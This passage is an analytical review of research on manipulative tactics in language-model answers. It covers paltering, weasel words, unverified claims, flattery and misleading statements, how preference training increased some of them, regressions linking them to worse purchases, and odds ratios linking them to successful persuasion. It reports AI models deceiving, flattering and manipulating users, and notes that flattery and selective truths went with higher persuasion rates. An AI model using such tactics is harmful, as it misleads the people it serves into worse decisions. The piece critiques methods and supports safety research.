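Adding a political viewpoint to a prompt had a similar effect on answers to the political questions. The rate of empty rhetoric rose from 4% to 36% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 9% to 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Llama's rate of paltering also rose, from 0% to 19%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the paper gives 25% for paltering and 54% for unverified claims, but it isn't clear whether these are the new rates or the increases. If 54% is the new rate, it is higher than the 36% rate of weasel words in Claude's answers without a viewpoint.

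These increases suggest that the models adapted their arguments to the user's politics. The coding scheme records the resulting weak arguments but not the adaptation.

Changing the task altered the counts much more. Llama 3.1 averaged 24.1 techniques per article when Jose and colleagues asked for propaganda and between two and three when they asked for neutral news. Telling GPT-4o to be a factual assistant and not to produce propaganda made little difference. When they then asked it for propaganda, the classifier still labelled 99% of its articles as propaganda.

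After further training with DPO on pairs in which the neutral article was preferred, Llama's average fell to 5.3 techniques per article. Preference training can therefore reduce tactics as well as increase them, depending on which answers it rewards.

### Which codes went with worse outcomes

A tactic can be common and harmless, or rare and very damaging. Liang and colleagues examined this with a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several features at once. The outcome, Y, was the customer's benefit score in Marketplace, from −1 (an unsuitable product) to 1 (the cheapest suitable one). The features were the four codes, each equal to 1 if o3-mini found the tactic in the answer and 0 if it did not:

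Y = β₀ + β_E E + β_W W + β_P P + β_U U + ε

E, W, P and U stand for empty rhetoric, weasel words, paltering and unverified claims, and ε is the variation that the codes don't explain. Each β is the average difference in benefit between answers with and without its tactic, holding the other three codes fixed. The table gives the estimates with their standard errors.

| Code | Before preference training | After preference training |
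|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 0.11 ± 0.10 | 0.08 ± 0.03 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.03 |
| Paltering | −0.49 ± 0.06 | −0.89 ± 0.08 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 ± 0.06 | −0.53 ± 0.07 |

Before training, paltering and unverified claims were associated with similar losses. After training, paltering was associated with the larger loss, a difference of 0.89 on a scale with a range of 2. The estimate for unverified claims barely changed. Empty rhetoric had no clear association with a worse outcome at either stage, and weasel words had none after training.

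Multiplying a tactic's frequency by its severity gives the average loss it causes per answer. Suppose paltering and unverified claims each appeared in 20% of answers before training, then rose by the reported 58 and 56 points, respectively. If the estimates were causal effects, the average loss per answer would grow from 0.10 to 0.69 for paltering and from 0.12 to 0.40 for unverified claims. Weasel words would cause no loss after training, however common they became.

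The estimates probably aren't purely causal, because the regression doesn't account for whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. When the product had that feature, there was little for the model to conceal and the customer was likely to do well anyway.

Suppose, for example, that the cheapest product is suitable in half of the scenarios. In these, the model never palters and the average benefit is 0.8. In the other half, the model palters in 80% of its answers, but the average benefit is −0.2 whether it palters or not. Answers with paltering then have an average benefit of −0.2, and answers without it average 0.63. The difference is −0.83, close to the published estimate, even though paltering has no effect in this example.

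The true effect is unlikely to be zero, because a customer who doesn't learn that a product lacks a feature is more likely to buy it. The direction of the estimate is therefore believable, but its size could be far too large. Random coding errors would instead tend to make the association look weaker. The researchers could easily improve the estimate by controlling for the scenario, since they know which features each product had.

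The same problem makes the change from −0.49 to −0.89 harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues conclude that paltering became more harmful. They could be right, for example if the model had previously left out minor drawbacks and now failed to mention the missing feature. The change could also mean that paltering became more concentrated in scenarios where customers were likely to do badly.

The paper doesn't make clear whose decisions the regression describes. It refers to both "humans" and "evaluators", and a language model played the customer in most of the group's earlier experiments. The paper also doesn't report the number of decisions. A shopping task can't show whether weasel words are harmless elsewhere, since a vague answer about a drug interaction could do more damage than one about a television.

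### Which tags went with successful persuasion

Jones and colleagues tested whether each tag predicted persuasion in the models' conversations with participants who had initially chosen the other answer. They counted a participant as persuaded if he or she switched to the adviser's answer. They first analyzed one tag at a time, adjusting for whether the position was true, the participant's initial confidence and the experiment. They then analyzed several tags together, and finally only the tags in the adviser's opening message.

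| Tag | Separate analysis (odds ratio) | Joint analysis (odds ratio) | Opening message (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1.55 | 1.83 | 2.49 |
| Misleading statements | 1.51 | 1.58 | Not significant |
| Appeals to authority | 0.56 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Acknowledgement | 0.39 | Not significant | Not significant |

If advisers succeeded in 70% of conversations without flattery, an odds ratio of 1.55 would mean they succeeded in 78% of conversations with it. If they also succeeded in 70% of conversations without acknowledgement, the odds ratio of 0.39 would mean they succeeded in 48% of conversations with it.

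The negative association for acknowledging someone's view disappeared in the joint analysis, which adjusted for the participant's disagreement and probing questions, as did the one for appeals to authority. The models acknowledged participants more often when participants disagreed, and a stubborn participant gives an adviser more reasons to write "I see why you'd think that, but...". The original association therefore doesn't show that acknowledgement puts people off.

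Flattery has the reverse problem, because it may be a result of persuasion rather than a cause. One of the examples of flattery in GPT-5.5's instructions is "you're spot on!", which an adviser would naturally say to someone it had just persuaded. The analysis of opening messages makes this less likely because it uses only the adviser's first message and adjusts for several features of the participant's first message. But those features don't capture everything that makes a participant easier both to compliment and to persuade, such as opening with "I'm not sure, maybe I got this wrong."

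Flattery doesn't seem necessary for persuasion. GPT-5 flattered people in only about 8% of its conversations, yet it persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in their first conversation.

The tag for misleading statements is the least reliable. Its association could also reflect reverse causation, because an adviser may urge a participant to choose a wrong answer only once the participant is nearly convinced.

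Jones and colleagues report no significant association for false statements, but this doesn't show that false statements are ineffective. Their use depended so heavily on the assigned position that very little variation was left to analyze after adjusting for whether that position was true.

More importantly, the odds ratio for flattery applies to persuasion in general, because a participant who switched from a wrong answer to the right one also counted as a success. The ratio could be the same for true and false positions. To find out which tactics mislead, researchers would need to analyse the false positions separately and compare them with the true ones.

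The two studies have broadly consistent results on misleading people with selective or irrelevant truths. This tactic was associated with worse purchases in the study by Liang and colleagues and with more persuasion in the Jones experiments. We can't tell from these studies whether it does more damage than flattery, because Liang and colleagues did not count flattery and the Jones experiments had no outcome equivalent to purchases.

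### Experiments that assign tactics

Random assignment would remove most of these problems, because participants who saw a tactic would otherwise be similar to those who didn't. Jones and colleagues say their own results on flattery need this kind of test.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) partly addresses these questions by measuring how often a model uses manipulative cues separately from how much people's beliefs or behaviour change. Its nine studies, with 10,101 participants in total, compare three conditions. In one, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative cues. In another, they gave it only the goal. In the third, participants made decisions using information cards instead of talking to a model.

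Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of instructing the model to manipulate. This comparison can't isolate the effect of one cue if the model uses several, and a model given only the goal may use the same cues without being told to manipulate.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested strategies more directly by randomly varying the persuasive strategy in the model's instructions. The instruction to provide facts and evidence changed people's opinions most. Instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Specific facts are among the strategies missing from the Jones study's published tags, so its list of predictors may not include the most effective strategy.

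Instructing a model to use a tactic can also change other parts of its answers. A model told to flatter people may also write longer messages, agree more often and ask more personal questions. Editing finished answers would give better control. To test paltering, half of the participants could read an answer that mentions a product's main drawback, while the other half read the same answer with that sentence replaced by a harmless one of the same length. To test flattery, the two versions could differ only in a compliment in the first line.

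An experiment to find which tactics mislead most should measure a decision with a known right answer and include both true and false recommendations. If 50% of participants chose the wrong product after reading an honest answer and 60% after reading the same answer edited to add a tactic, researchers would need about 385 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing four tactics against the same honest answer would take about 1,900 people, which is well within the range of recent persuasion studies.
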